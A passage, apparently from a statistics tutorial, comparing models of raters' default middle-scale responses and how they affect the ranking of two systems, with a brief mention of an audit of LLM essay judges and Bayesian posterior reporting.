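| One spike, same rate for both | 3.71 | 3.77 | B |
| One spike, separate rates | 4.00 | 3.60 | A |
| Free cut points, no spike | 3.50 | 3.54 | B |
| Rater-level spikes, separate rates for each system | 4.00 | 3.60 | A, with a wider interval |

The models without a spike count every 3 as a judgement, so if they fit well, their averages match the observed ones. A shared default rate multiplies both averages' distance from 3 by the same factor, so it can't change their order. System A moves ahead only if its raters really default more often, so the researchers need planted items from both systems before they publish the corrected ranking.

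Many rankings will survive the correction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, found that harshness mattered for absolute scores but couldn't show that it changed the ranking of the judges themselves. When the order depends on the statistical model, a Bayesian fit can show how strongly the data support that order. If system A has the higher average in 70% of the posterior draws, reporting that 70% is more informative than just listing A first.
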